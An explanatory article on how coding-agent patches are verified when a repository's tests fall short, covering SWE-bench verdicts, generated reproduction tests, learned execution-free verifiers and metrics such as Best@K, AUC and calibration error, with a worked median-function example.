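# Generated reproduction tests and learned verifiers for judging code fixes without adequate tests

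## What a verifier does when a repository's tests fall short

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a software repository, editing its files and running commands. Given an issue (a written report of a bug or missing behaviour), the agent produces a patch, which is a set of code changes proposed as the fix. A verifier is any procedure that judges or scores a patch's correctness. The usual verifier is a set of tests written by the repository's developers. Many repositories have too few tests, or tests that don't cover the reported bug, so researchers have developed substitutes. A language model can write a new test from the issue, a trained model can score the patch without running it, and a hybrid verifier combines test results with a trained model's score.

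### The normal verdict

Most current practice follows the procedure in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of real GitHub issues. An evaluation program applies the patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass on correctly fixed code, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Regression tests pass before the fix and should still pass after it, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. The patch counts as correct only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix therefore gets the same verdict as an attempt that produced no valid patch.

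OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue reporting that `kernS`, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developers' test calls `kernS` on the same input and checks that it returns the formula 2*x/(x-1). The test fails on the old code because the call crashes, and it passes on the fixed code. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the test.

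A new test may fail on the old code because the bug is there, or because the test calls a function that only the developers' fix introduces and so cannot run. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a pipeline for building benchmarks, calls the second pattern "error2pass" and treats such issues as unsuitable because they can make a model look weaker than it is. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a dataset from robot software, also does not count tests that fail to compile before the fix, and that rule alone removed 96 candidate issues.

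The fail-to-pass tests come from the same pull request (a bundle of changes submitted for merging) as the reference patch, the fix that the developers merged. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, which they chose partly because popular projects tend to have better test coverage. They kept only merged requests that resolved an issue, changed test files, contained at least one fail-to-pass test, and installed and ran without errors. That left 2,294 tasks, with a median of 51 tests per task to check that existing behaviour has not broken. The benchmark therefore contains only issues on which the normal verdict works. For an issue that is still open, usually nobody has written the fail-to-pass test yet. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) cite this as one difference between issue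 resolution and older research on automated program repair, which assumed that a bug-triggering test was available.

### Two benchmarks

Researchers measure most verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that OpenAI released in 2024. To build it, 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for unclear issue texts and unfair tests. Three developers labelled each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developer tests for the remaining tasks serve as ground truth for evaluating verifiers, but *UTBoost* (2025) found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

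*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) turned the same kind of issue into a test-writing task. A model receives the issue and the code, but not the reference patch, and must write a reproduction test, one that fails while the bug is present and passes once the patch is applied. The benchmark uses the patch only for grading. A model succeeds if it writes at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that still fails after the patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) counts 433 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as usable for this task.

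### Three shortages and their substitutes

Even in well-kept repositories, the existing tests usually miss the bug. Mündler and colleagues counted about 120 existing tests per issue on average, and these already executed 70% of the lines that needed patching, but the average number of fail-to-pass tests among them was 0.0. One reason is that coverage shows only that a line ran, not whether any test checked the result. Another is that developers tend to notice a failing test. The existing suite therefore cannot distinguish a fix from no fix, since an empty patch passes every regression test. Existing tests can also count against a good patch. On average, 1.5 of them per issue passed before the reference patch and failed after it, presumably because they checked for the old behaviour. One issue had 607 such tests, so a few extreme cases may account for much of this average.

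When a repository's tests fall short, a verifier runs a generated reproduction test alongside the existing regression tests. Agents do not reliably write such a test without being asked. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 50.4% of the 4,387 agent-written pull requests that changed the code under test included no test changes.

Other repositories run but have no useful tests. How common they are depends on which repositories one counts. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (2017) found test files in only 17.17% of 82,447 open-source projects, but more than three quarters of those projects were small or very small, and among the large ones the share was 67.2%. *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems* (2024) cites shares of 61.65% for over 20,000 non-trivial GitHub projects and 8% for non-trivial open-source Android apps. These figures are old,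 and they measure only whether tests exist, which is a much weaker condition than having tests that would catch a bad patch.

When a repository's tests fall short, generated tests must both reproduce the bug and check that a fix doesn't break the surrounding behavior. The second job is harder because an issue report describes what is broken but seldom what must stay the same. Individual generated tests are also weak evidence of whether a patch is correct. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that typically fewer than 20% were distinguishing tests, meaning their results differ between correct and incorrect patches. A few were toxic tests, which pass an incorrect patch and fail a correct one, and for some problems these made up as much as 10%. This is the main argument for a hybrid verifier when the code runs but has no developer-written tests, because the learned score can break ties among patches with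 the same generated-test results.

Finally, some code can't be run, or would take more effort to run than it's worth. Running a test suite takes the right language version, every library the project depends on and a working test command, usually packed into a container image built with Docker. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many private, enterprise and legacy codebases lack a reproducible environment or a comprehensive test suite, but gives no count. Automated set-up has had mixed success. *SWE-Factory*'s agents, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini, produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, or 40.1%. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a much better result for a newer system, SetupX, which passed on 92% of 100 Python repositories, compared with 73% for Claude Code. The same research also showed how much such figures depend on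 the check. A static scan for missing imports passed 90% of repositories, but only 38% passed when the dependencies were actually imported inside the container. Which code can be run is therefore changing, and nobody seems to know exactly how much still can't be.

When a repository's tests fall short, an execution-free verifier can take their place. This is a learned model that scores a patch without running it. Some of these models read only the issue and the patch, or the record of the agent's attempt. Dockerless also searches the repository for evidence. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict what the tests would have reported. Dockerless needs the reference patch as an input, and SWE-World's test predictor needs the text of the tests. An open issue has neither, so both designs are better suited to training on issues that developers have already solved than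 to judging a new fix.

A learned, execution-free verifier can be used in any of these situations, even when the code can run. However, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution as the main basis for a reward when running the code takes few resources.

### Three uses of a verdict

When an agent makes several attempts at the same issue, a verifier can score the resulting patches and select the one with the highest score. Papers often call this test-time scaling. The verifier only has to rank a correct patch first, so the order of the others doesn't matter.

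A verifier can also filter training data. Developers run an agent on thousands of issues and record each trajectory, the full log of an attempt with its reasoning, commands, outputs and final patch. They then fine-tune a model on the trajectories whose patches the verifier rates highly. Zeng and colleagues kept the top 4,000 of 16,000 trajectories. The filter can discard many good trajectories, which only shrinks the training set, as long as it lets few bad ones through.

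The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes the policy (the model that writes the patches) more likely to repeat attempts that scored well and less likely to repeat those that scored badly. Every score changes the policy, so every score has to reflect the quality of the attempt. GRPO, the training algorithm that Zeng and colleagues use, compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same issue, so one undeserved high score also lowers the relative reward of the correct attempts at that issue.

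*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a verifier that is good at selecting fixes may still fail as a training reward. Two execution-free verifiers were almost equally good selectors, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as rewards, the first supported steady improvement, while training with the second became unstable and eventually collapsed. The second verifier was worse at separating correct from incorrect attempts across the whole range, and its scores were about three times further from the true success rates. Because the experiment compared only one pair of verifiers, which differed in both respects, it cannot show which fault caused the collapse.

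### How to measure a verifier

Pass@K is the share of issues for which at least one of K candidate patches is correct. Best@K is the share for which the verifier selects a correct patch from those K; some papers call it RM@K or TTS@K. Suppose an agent writes five patches for each of four issues, and three issues get at least one correct patch. Pass@5 is then 75%. If the verifier picks a correct patch for two of those three issues, Best@5 is 50%. Best@K can't exceed Pass@K, and a verifier is useful only if its Best@K is higher than picking patches at random would give.

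*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) measures all three quantities. The model Qwen3-32B wrote 16 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Pass@16 was 51.4%, a random pick was correct for 22.6% of issues, and the best verifier tested reached a Best@16 of 40.6%. That verifier therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

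AUC is the probability that a verifier scores a random correct patch above a random incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It can be counted by hand for five patches, here with scores from two imaginary verifiers:

| Patch | Correct? | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | no | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | yes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | no | 0.4 | 0.6 |
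| E | no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Patches A and C are correct and B, D and E are incorrect, which makes six pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch. Verifier 1 ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Its only error is ranking C below B. Verifier 2 ranks A above all three incorrect patches but C below them, so it gets three pairs right, for an AUC of 0.5. Both verifiers select a correct patch, A. But if Verifier 2's scores were used as a reward, training would discourage the policy from writing C, which is also correct.

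Published AUC values can overstate how well a verifier chooses among patches for the same issue. Shum and colleagues compute theirs over all attempts at all 500 issues together, so many of the pairs compare a correct patch for one issue with an incorrect patch for another. A verifier that only recognised easy issues would score above 0.5 on such a pool but be useless for choosing among patches for one issue.

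Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a verifier's confidence scores and how often it is right. The calculation groups patches with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and the share of its patches that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a verifier gives ten patches a score of 0.9 and six are correct, the gap for that group is 0.3. If it gives ten others a score of 0.2 and two are correct, the gap is zero, and the ECE across both groups is 0.15.

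A verifier can do well on AUC and badly on calibration error, or the reverse. Dividing all twenty of those scores by ten would raise the calibration error to 0.345, but their order would stay the same, and so would the AUC and every selection. If 40% of the patches in a pool were correct, a verifier that gave every patch a score of 0.4 would have a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

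## How language models write tests that reproduce an issue

Suppose a small statistics library contains this function:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[(len(ordered) - 1) // 2]
```

A user opens an issue: `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 2, but the answer should be 2.5. The function always returns a single element from the middle of the sorted list. That works for lists of odd length, but for an even number of values the median is the average of the middle two. A language model that reads the issue and tries to write a reproduction test might produce any of these:

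| Name | Test | On the buggy code | On the fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-list test | `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` | fails | passes |
| Odd-list test | `assert median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | passes | passes |
| Bad-import test | the even-list assertion, after importing `median` from `stats.core`, which does not exist | crashes | crashes |

Only the even-list test reproduces the issue. The odd-list test calls the right function but doesn't trigger the bug, so it would pass even with a patch that changed nothing. The bad-import test fails on the buggy code, but only because of its own faulty import, so it would still fail after any patch, even a correct one.

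Anyone who has the fix can run all three tests on both versions of the code and keep the one that fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Before a fix exists, the tests can only be run on the buggy code. The odd-list test is still easy to reject, because it passes while the bug is present. The even-list and bad-import tests both fail, so telling them apart requires reading the error message. A fourth, wrong-value test, `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3`, is harder to reject, because it fails in the right function, on the right input, with an ordinary assertion error. Only someone who knows the correct median can rule it out. The design of a test generator therefore depends mostly on whether it can use the fix.

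### With the fix in hand

Training tasks built from a project's history come with a fix, because each task starts from a past commit (a saved change to the repository). SWEGEN, the procedure behind the more than 8,100 tasks in *R2E-Gym*, selects small, focused commits from Python repositories, with at most five changed non-test files and 100 edited lines. It tries several combinations of dependency versions until the old code installs. If the commit came with fail-to-pass tests, SWEGEN uses them.

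If it did not, a language model writes the tests. The method resembles that of Agentless, an earlier repair pipeline that prompts a model for a reproduction test without letting it explore the repository, but SWEGEN also puts the developers' fix in the prompt. For the median bug, the model would read the changed line that averages the two middle values and write some tests, and SWEGEN would keep only those that fail before the fix and pass after it. This would remove the tests with an odd-length list, a bad import or a wrong expected value without anyone reading an error message.

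This filter doesn't catch the "error2pass" pattern, which SWE-Factory excludes. If the developers' fix adds a helper function, `_middle_pair`, and a generated test calls it directly, the test counts as fail-to-pass because the function doesn't exist before the fix. But the test would reject a correct patch that does the averaging inline. A model that has the fix in its prompt is probably more likely to write such a test.

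SWEGEN writes the issue last. A model receives the commit message, the patch, the test code and the test output from before and after the fix, and uses them to write a bug report. The prompt requires the failing input and the expected behaviour, and forbids naming the test or giving away the solution. *R2E-Gym* also includes the tests in its prompt, because models given only the code change often wrote generic descriptions. A synthetic issue therefore probably matches its tests more closely than a human-written issue does, since the model used the tests to write it.

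*R2E-Gym* also compares real and synthetic data. A model trained on 400 trajectories from real issues resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on 400 from synthetic issues resolved 27.8%, a difference of one issue in 500. It isn't clear exactly what was compared, because the main text describes real GitHub issues against synthetic problem statements, while the figure caption mentions synthetic issues and test cases. Neither gives the number of synthetic tasks that relied on generated tests, and SWEGEN generates tests only where a commit has none of its own. The result is good evidence that synthetic issue texts can replace human ones in training, but weak evidence about generated tests.

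### Many samples and a vote

When a bug hasn't been fixed yet, running a generated test can confirm that it fails, but whether it fails for the reported reason must be inferred. In *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (Kang, Yoon and Yoo, 2022), a system called LIBRO wrote at least one test that compiled and failed for 570 of 750 Java bugs, but it wrote a test that reproduced the bug for only 251. Earlier tools had mostly avoided this problem by handling only crashes, where a program can compare the test's stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the error) with the one in the report, but the typical bug produces a wrong value and no stack trace.

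LIBRO takes little input beyond the bug report. Its prompt contains two example reports with their tests, the new report, the request "Provide a self-contained example that reproduces this issue", and the opening words of a Java test method. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, writes the test by continuing this text. LIBRO samples 50 tests this way. It inserts each one into the existing test class that shares the most vocabulary with it, and adds missing imports by searching the project for the class names the test uses. A similar step might well fix the bad-import test.

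LIBRO then runs every test on the buggy program, keeps those that compile and fail, and groups them by error type and message. If 30 of the 50 median tests fail with "expected 2.5, got 2" and the rest fail in different ways, the large group suggests the model has understood the report. If no group is larger than a set threshold, LIBRO shows the developer nothing. Otherwise it ranks the tests, preferring those whose code or error output contains behaviour mentioned in the report, then those from larger groups, then shorter ones.

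LIBRO does not revise a test based on its result, so it can only replace a bad test by sampling another. The number of bugs it reproduced grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, from a median of 173 with ten samples to 251 with fifty. Agreement among the samples helped predict whether LIBRO had reproduced a bug. When Kang and colleagues raised the agreement threshold from 1 to 10, the share of selected bugs with a valid test rose from 63% to 84%, but the share of reproducible bugs that LIBRO kept fell from 87% to 42%. However, agreement measures how consistent the model is, so fifty samples that misread the report in the same way will also agree.

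Missing repository context also limited LIBRO. It reproduced none of 13 recent bugs in Checkstyle, a Java code checker, because the project's tests depend heavily on external files that LIBRO could not access.

### Planning, repair and candidate patches

Later systems give the model selected parts of the repository. *Otter* (2025) describes a pipeline that locates code relevant to the issue and has the model plan its actions and reconsider the plan before generating a test. Rule-based programs trim the code that goes into the model's prompts, check the generated tests and repair some of the faults they find. A failed check on the test's code thus prompts a correction, and such a check could catch the bad import without running any code.

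An extended version, Otter++, writes five candidate tests, each from a different prompt. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) lists the prompts as planner, full, testLoc, patchLoc and none, which differ in how much of the located context they include. This variety helps when localisation picks the wrong file, because a prompt without that file may do better than one that includes it.

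The next version, e-Otter++, adds feedback from running the tests. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes how e-Otter++ first generates more varied tests by rewording the issue and hiding parts of the context. It then runs each test on the old code and repairs the test over several rounds. It also uses the output of each run to choose new context to include in the repair prompt with the error message.

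Its last step gets around the missing fix by generating substitutes for it. A coding agent writes several candidate patches, and e-Otter++ uses the tests' results on those patches to select a single test. *DPIAgent* (2026), which adopts this step for its own system, spells out a version of the rule. It uses six candidate tests, one from the original issue and five from rewordings of it, and three patches written by SWE-agent, a general-purpose coding agent. Each test *t* gets the score

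S(*t*) = the number of patches on which *t* passes, given that *t* fails on the old code.

Tests with a score of zero drop out, unless every test scores zero. The highest score wins, and ties go to the test with higher average code coverage. Suppose that for the median bug patches A and B average the two middle values, while patch C mistakenly returns the upper one:

| Test | Old code | Patch A (2.5) | Patch B (2.5) | Patch C (3) | Score |
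|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-list test | fails | passes | passes | fails | 2 |
| Wrong-value test | fails | fails | fails | passes | 1 |
| Odd-list test | passes | passes | passes | passes | 0 |
| Bad-import test | crashes | crashes | crashes | crashes | 0 |

The even-list test wins. The intuition in *DPIAgent* is that a test that works with several different fixes is more likely to capture the real bug than to fit one particular patch. That holds only if the patches make different mistakes. If two of the three patches had returned 3, the wrong-value test would have won and then rejected every correct patch. Choosing a test by majority vote among generated patches and then using it to judge generated patches is somewhat circular. Selection raised the success rate by 8.0 percentage points with GPT-5-mini but by only 2.4 with Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model. *DPIAgent* attributes the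 smaller gain to subtler differences between Opus 4.5's candidate tests.

### Checking the cause of a failure

Another approach, *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to check whether each test failure matches the issue, and stops when one does.

The model reads the issue and proposes several possible root causes, mutually exclusive where possible. Each cause gets its own prompt for writing a test. The model also picks out relevant files from the repository's directory listing. It then writes a short guide to testing in the project from memory, given only the project's name, its version and the issue. Nashid and colleagues acknowledge that this favours popular open-source projects and may not generalise to private or obscure ones.

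Once a test exists, a linter (a program that checks code without running it) sends any problems back to the model. Issue2Test then runs the test on the buggy code in a container, and the result determines the next step:

- If the test passes, a prompt tells the model that the bug is still there and asks for a version that fails because of it.
- If an assertion fails, the model compares the failure with the issue. It accepts the test if they match and revises the assertion if they don't.
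- If the test crashes or doesn't compile, the model decides whether the issue accounts for the error. A report of a crash should produce a crash, so Issue2Test accepts a matching runtime error. For any other error it searches the repository for missing imports and has the model repair the test.

The loop runs for at most 20 rounds. If different root causes have led to several failing tests, the model ranks the tests and returns one. For the median bug, the odd-list test would go back because it passes, and the bad-import test would go to repair. What happens to the wrong-value test depends on whether the model detects that the expected value in the issue is 2.5, not 3.

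In one real case, users of Django, a Python web framework, could no longer override a method that returns a field's display text. The first generated test could not run because its example class did not belong to any installed application. The model diagnosed the problem and added the missing application label. On the next run, an assertion failed because the method did not return the override's text, and the model correctly recognized this failure as the reported issue.

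The model can also be wrong that a test's failure matches the issue. An issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, asked for an existing setting to affect one more section of the output. The generated test failed with an assertion error, the model declared a direct match, and the loop stopped, but the test still failed after the developers' fix. Two other Sphinx issues, and one in the plotting library seaborn, also ended with tests that failed both before and after the fix. In such cases, the loop relied on the model's plausible explanation without running the test on the fixed code. The prompt used when a generated test passes carries a similar risk, because a model told to make a test fail can always do so by setting a wrong expected value.

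Much of the difficulty lies in getting a test to run at all in an unfamiliar project, and misread failures are not the main obstacle. Nashid and colleagues found that 27.9% of test cases failed at the stage that repairs crashes and compilation errors.

### Starting from a test that passes

AssertFlip, a method by Khatib, Mathews and Nagappan, gets a test's set-up working before making the test fail. As Zhang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *ReProAgent* (2026), the model writes a test that passes on the buggy code by asserting the buggy behaviour, and then inverts the assertion. The method relies on the observation that language models are better at writing valid tests that pass than tests that fail.

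For the median bug, the model would start with `assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2`. If this test passes, the import works, the function accepts the input and the bug behaves as reported. The bad-import test would fail at this step. The inverted test then fails on the buggy code. Since only the assertion has changed, the failure is very unlikely to come from a broken set-up.

The usefulness of the inverted test depends on what replaces the old assertion. A negation, `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) != 2`, fails on the buggy code and passes with the correct fix, but a patch that returned 3 would also pass. Replacing the 2 in the old assertion with 2.5 gives the even-list test. The passing run doesn't show that the answer should be 2.5, so the model still has to take it from the issue or work it out.

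### Agents that diagnose before they write

The systems described so far follow a fixed sequence of steps, but in two systems from 2026 the model chooses its own actions within broad stages. Zhang and colleagues argue that keyword search alone tends to miss a bug's path, which often crosses several files. They also argue that writing a test involves planning that earlier methods skip or reduce to a prompt.

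ReProAgent has four stages. In each, the agent can search and read files, run shell commands, try out Python code and query a graph of the repository's classes, functions and the calls between them. In the first stage, the agent narrows the search from files to functions to lines, and gives a reason and a confidence score for each suspicious place. In the second, it traces the path from the triggering call to the visible failure. In the third, it plans a test, specifying the required set-up, the smallest input that triggers the bug and the expected result. The agent writes the test only in the fourth stage, and then runs it on the buggy code.

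A Django issue shows how the diagnosis helps. When Django encoded and then decoded a message whose `extra_tags` field was an empty string, the field became `None`. The agent traced this to a condition in the encoder that treated an empty string as a missing field. Its test encodes and decodes such a message and asserts that the field is still an empty string. In the same experiments, LIBRO and Issue2Test both failed to produce a correct test for this issue.

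A test that passes on the buggy code goes back for revision. For a test that fails, the model makes three comparisons:

- Does the test match the issue in the function it targets, the conditions it sets up and what it asserts?
- Does the failure follow from the test's logic, and not from a syntax error, a missing dependency or a faulty environment?
- Does the error message or type of failure match the report?

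A mismatch in any of them sends the test back with the review attached, for up to 20 rounds. Issue2Test already compared the failure with the issue, so the new step is also checking the test against each of them. This step helps with the wrong-value test. Comparing that test directly with the issue shows that the expected value should be 2.5, even though the failure message, "2 is not equal to 3", looks like the reported bug. If the issue had only said that `median` gives the wrong answer for even-length lists, the model would have had to work out the right answer itself, and the review would have relied on the same knowledge as the test.

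DPIAgent has just two phases, and its main idea is the boundary between them. In the exploration phase the agent can read files, run commands and search a graph of the code. To move on, it must call a tool named `ready_to_write_test` and fill in a summary with six fields. For the median bug these might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bug location | `median` in `stats.py` |
| Root cause | the index selects one element even when the list has two middle elements |
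| Expected and actual behaviour | 2.5 and 2 |
| How to reproduce it | call `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` |
| Existing tests to follow | `tests/test_stats.py` |
| Test plan | add one test to that file, asserting 2.5 |

The system then replaces the agent's exploration tools with an editor and a command line. The agent keeps its full history, writes the test, runs it and decides whether to revise it. No separate review step triggers a rewrite, although the selection by candidate patches can come at the end.

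Experiments in *DPIAgent* suggest that separating the two phases accounts for most of the improvement. Merging them into one loop lowered the success rate by 6.6 points with GPT-5-mini and 9.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. Removing the summary lowered it by about 3.4 points with either model, and leaving every tool available throughout lowered it by 1.6 and 2.8 points, respectively. Adding the six-field summary to an ordinary SWE-agent prompt, without separate phases, lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate by 5.2 points, while using two phases with SWE-agent's ordinary tools raised it by 12.9.

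The structure seems to help mainly by improving the first draft of the test. A language model judged whether each agent's first draft was ready, and with GPT-5-mini the average number rated ready rose from 270 to 333 out of 433 issues. More than 90% of the drafts rated ready ended as fail-to-pass tests, but this figure overstates the judge's accuracy because the procedure also counted a draft as ready whenever it had already succeeded without further edits.

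The benefit shrinks as models improve. DPIAgent outscored plain SWE-agent by 14.2 points with GPT-5-mini, 9.2 with GPT-5 and 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.5. A strong model apparently does much of this diagnosis unprompted, or recovers from a poor first draft, so the elaborate designs may help most with small or cheap models.

### Models trained to write tests

All of these systems prompt an existing model. *SWE-Tester* (Soni, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned several families of open models for this task on 41,000 examples from 2,600 repositories, which raised success rates by up to 10 percentage points. Performance improved with larger models, more training data and more computation per issue. According to *DPIAgent*, SWE-Tester finds relevant code with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, so it is similar to the fixed pipelines.

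*R2E-Gym* instead trains a testing agent. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 2,203 trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests. The agent inspects the repository and its existing tests, writes a script, runs it and revises it based on the output, for up to 40 steps in the training examples. The prompt also contains fixed starter code from Django that shows how to configure a test. This example mainly improved the formatting of the output and helped test generation on about 2% of problems.

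*R2E-Gym* filtered its training trajectories very little and included both successful and unsuccessful attempts, so the agent learned partly from tests that did not work. The training data came from past commits whose fixes were available, so *R2E-Gym* could have kept only the trajectories that ended in fail-to-pass tests. It does not report whether stricter filtering would have produced a better agent.

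Each script contains ten tests, while most of the other systems aim for one. They are meant to cover different inputs and corner cases, to expose a patch that handles only the example in the issue. For `median`, a script might test two values, an unsorted list, negative numbers and a long list of even length. A patch that returned 2.5 for every four-element list would pass the even-list test but fail several of these.

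Testing more inputs also requires the agent to guess more of the expected outputs. The issue gives the right answer for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and the definition of a median determines the answer for most other lists, but the issue doesn't cover `median([])`, which raises an `IndexError` in the original function. If the agent guesses that it should return `None`, its test will fail a correct patch that leaves this behaviour unchanged. If an incorrect patch happens to return `None`, the test becomes toxic and counts in favour of the wrong fix.

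## How accurate generated tests are, and how well they sort patches

Researchers usually report a test generator's accuracy as its fail-to-pass rate, the share of issues for which it writes a valid reproduction test. On SWT-Bench, the best rate rose from under 20% in 2024 to over 80% in August 2026, although the newer figures come from an easier set of issues. This rate describes how a test behaves with one known fix, the reference patch, but a verifier has to judge unchecked patches. The few experiments on that task have found much smaller gains.

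### Fail-to-pass rates on SWT-Bench

Most papers use one of two subsets of SWT-Bench: Lite, with 276 issues, or Verified, with 433 issues from the human-screened SWE-bench Verified. In the early Lite results listed by Zhang and colleagues, prompting GPT-4 without an agent succeeded on 9.4% of issues. SWE-agent, also with GPT-4, succeeded on 15.9%, and SWE-agent+, a variant by the SWT-Bench team, on 18.5%.

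The table below combines later figures from Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) and *DPIAgent* (August 2026). Both papers took most results for older systems from the original papers or the public leaderboard.

| System | Model | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBRO | GPT-4o | 14.1% | 17.8% |
| Otter++ | GPT-4o | 29.0% | 37.4% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | 38.0% | 45.5% |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 62.1% |
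| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | 38.0% | 62.4% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 70.3% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5-mini | – | 74.3% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | – | 79.8% |
| DPIAgent | GPT-5 | – | 81.8% |
| DPIAgent with test selection | GPT-5 | – | 86.2% |

Every system with results on both subsets scored higher on Verified than on Lite, and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, scored 24 points higher. A Lite figure from 2024 therefore can't be compared directly with a Verified figure from 2026. Even on Verified alone, scores have risen a lot since LIBRO.

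ReProAgent's two headline figures leave out a few issues. They correspond to 156 successes on 267 Lite issues and 303 on 431 Verified issues, while its results with other models are consistent with totals of 276 and 433. Counting the missing Lite issues as failures would lower the Lite figure to 56.5%, slightly below the 56.9% that the same design reached with the open model Qwen3-Coder.

Better models account for much of the progress. Mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent whose only tool is a command line, scored 38.8% on Verified with GPT-5-mini, 54.3% with GPT-5 and 76.7% with Claude Opus 4.5. DPIAgent, which has a more elaborate design, scored 79.0% with Opus 4.5, only 2.3 points more. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

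Small differences at the top of the table mean little. DPIAgent's lead over OpenHands with GPT-5 is two points, or about nine issues. With Claude Opus 4.5 the lead is larger, 79.0% to 73.9%, but OpenHands reproduced none of the roughly 45 Sphinx and Astropy issues. Every other agent running on Opus 4.5 reproduced at least a quarter of the issues in each of those projects, so a fault in the set-up seems likelier than a complete inability to test them. If OpenHands had matched SWE-agent on those two projects, its overall rate would have been about 80%.

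Results also vary widely between projects. ReProAgent reproduced 22 of 24 issues in the machine-learning library scikit-learn and 160 of 216 in Django, but only 6 of 28 in Sphinx. DPIAgent with GPT-5 did better on Sphinx, at 53.6%, still well below its overall rate. *DPIAgent* suggests that Sphinx's complex build state makes its bugs hard to reproduce. Because half of the issues in Verified come from Django, a generator's overall rate depends heavily on how well it handles that one popular, well-tested web framework.

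Running the tests and revising them matters more than any other part of ReProAgent. With Qwen3-Coder, its rate on Verified fell from 60.1% to 22.9% when Zhang and colleagues removed the revision loop and the review of each failure. They removed both together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing any one of the earlier stages, such as the search for the faulty code, lowered the rate by 2.3 to 4.2 points. The search still matters. With GPT-5-mini, the agent wrote a valid test for 85.3% of issues when it had found the right code and for 60.8% when it had not. Harder issues probably make both steps fail, so the gap overstates what better searching would achieve.

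Some papers also report coverage, the share of the lines changed by the fix that a test executes. Coverage is a poor substitute for the fail-to-pass rate. With GPT-5-mini, SWE-agent's tests covered 80.1% of these lines and DPIAgent's covered 76.0%, but the share of issues reproduced was 14 percentage points lower for SWE-agent.

### Java and private code

SWT-Bench contains only Python projects. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2026) assembled 250 issues from 13 open-source Java projects and adapted e-Otter++ to Java. The adapted system wrote a valid test for 43.6% of the issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46.4% with GPT-5.2.

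Java is harder partly because a test must compile before it can run, and a wrong package or missing import breaks the build. About 15% of the public Java issues came with tests in new files, so the generator can't always add to an existing file with the right set-up. The adapted system therefore writes a new file for every issue, and chooses its package and location from those already in the repository. First drafts succeeded on 30.4% of issues with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.0% with GPT-5.2. Up to ten rounds of running and revising raised both to about 40%, and choosing among six candidate tests produced the remaining gain.

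The Java benchmark is also more lenient than some Python datasets in one respect. If a test calls a class that only the fix introduces, the test won't compile against the old code, and the benchmark counts the compile error as the required failure. SWE-Factory's rule against "error2pass" issues would exclude such a test. A stricter rule could only lower the Java rates.

Results were far worse on private code. Ahmed and Shinnar collected 150 issues from an internal IBM project. The system, run without its final step of choosing among candidate tests, wrote a valid test for only six (4%). They then used a model to add the names of new classes and functions from the real fix to each issue, and the number of valid tests rose to 30 (20%). A developer could perhaps supply such names in advance, but an automatic verifier would not have them for an open issue.

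A language model classified 84% of the private issues as feature requests, compared with 29% of the public ones. The private fixes also added an average of 2.6 new files, and the generator cannot predict the names of classes that don't exist yet. On the 24 private issues that did report bugs, it succeeded on 11, or 45.8%, close to the 44.1% for public bug reports. However, only the private issues had the added hints, and 24 is a small sample.

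### Why generated tests fail

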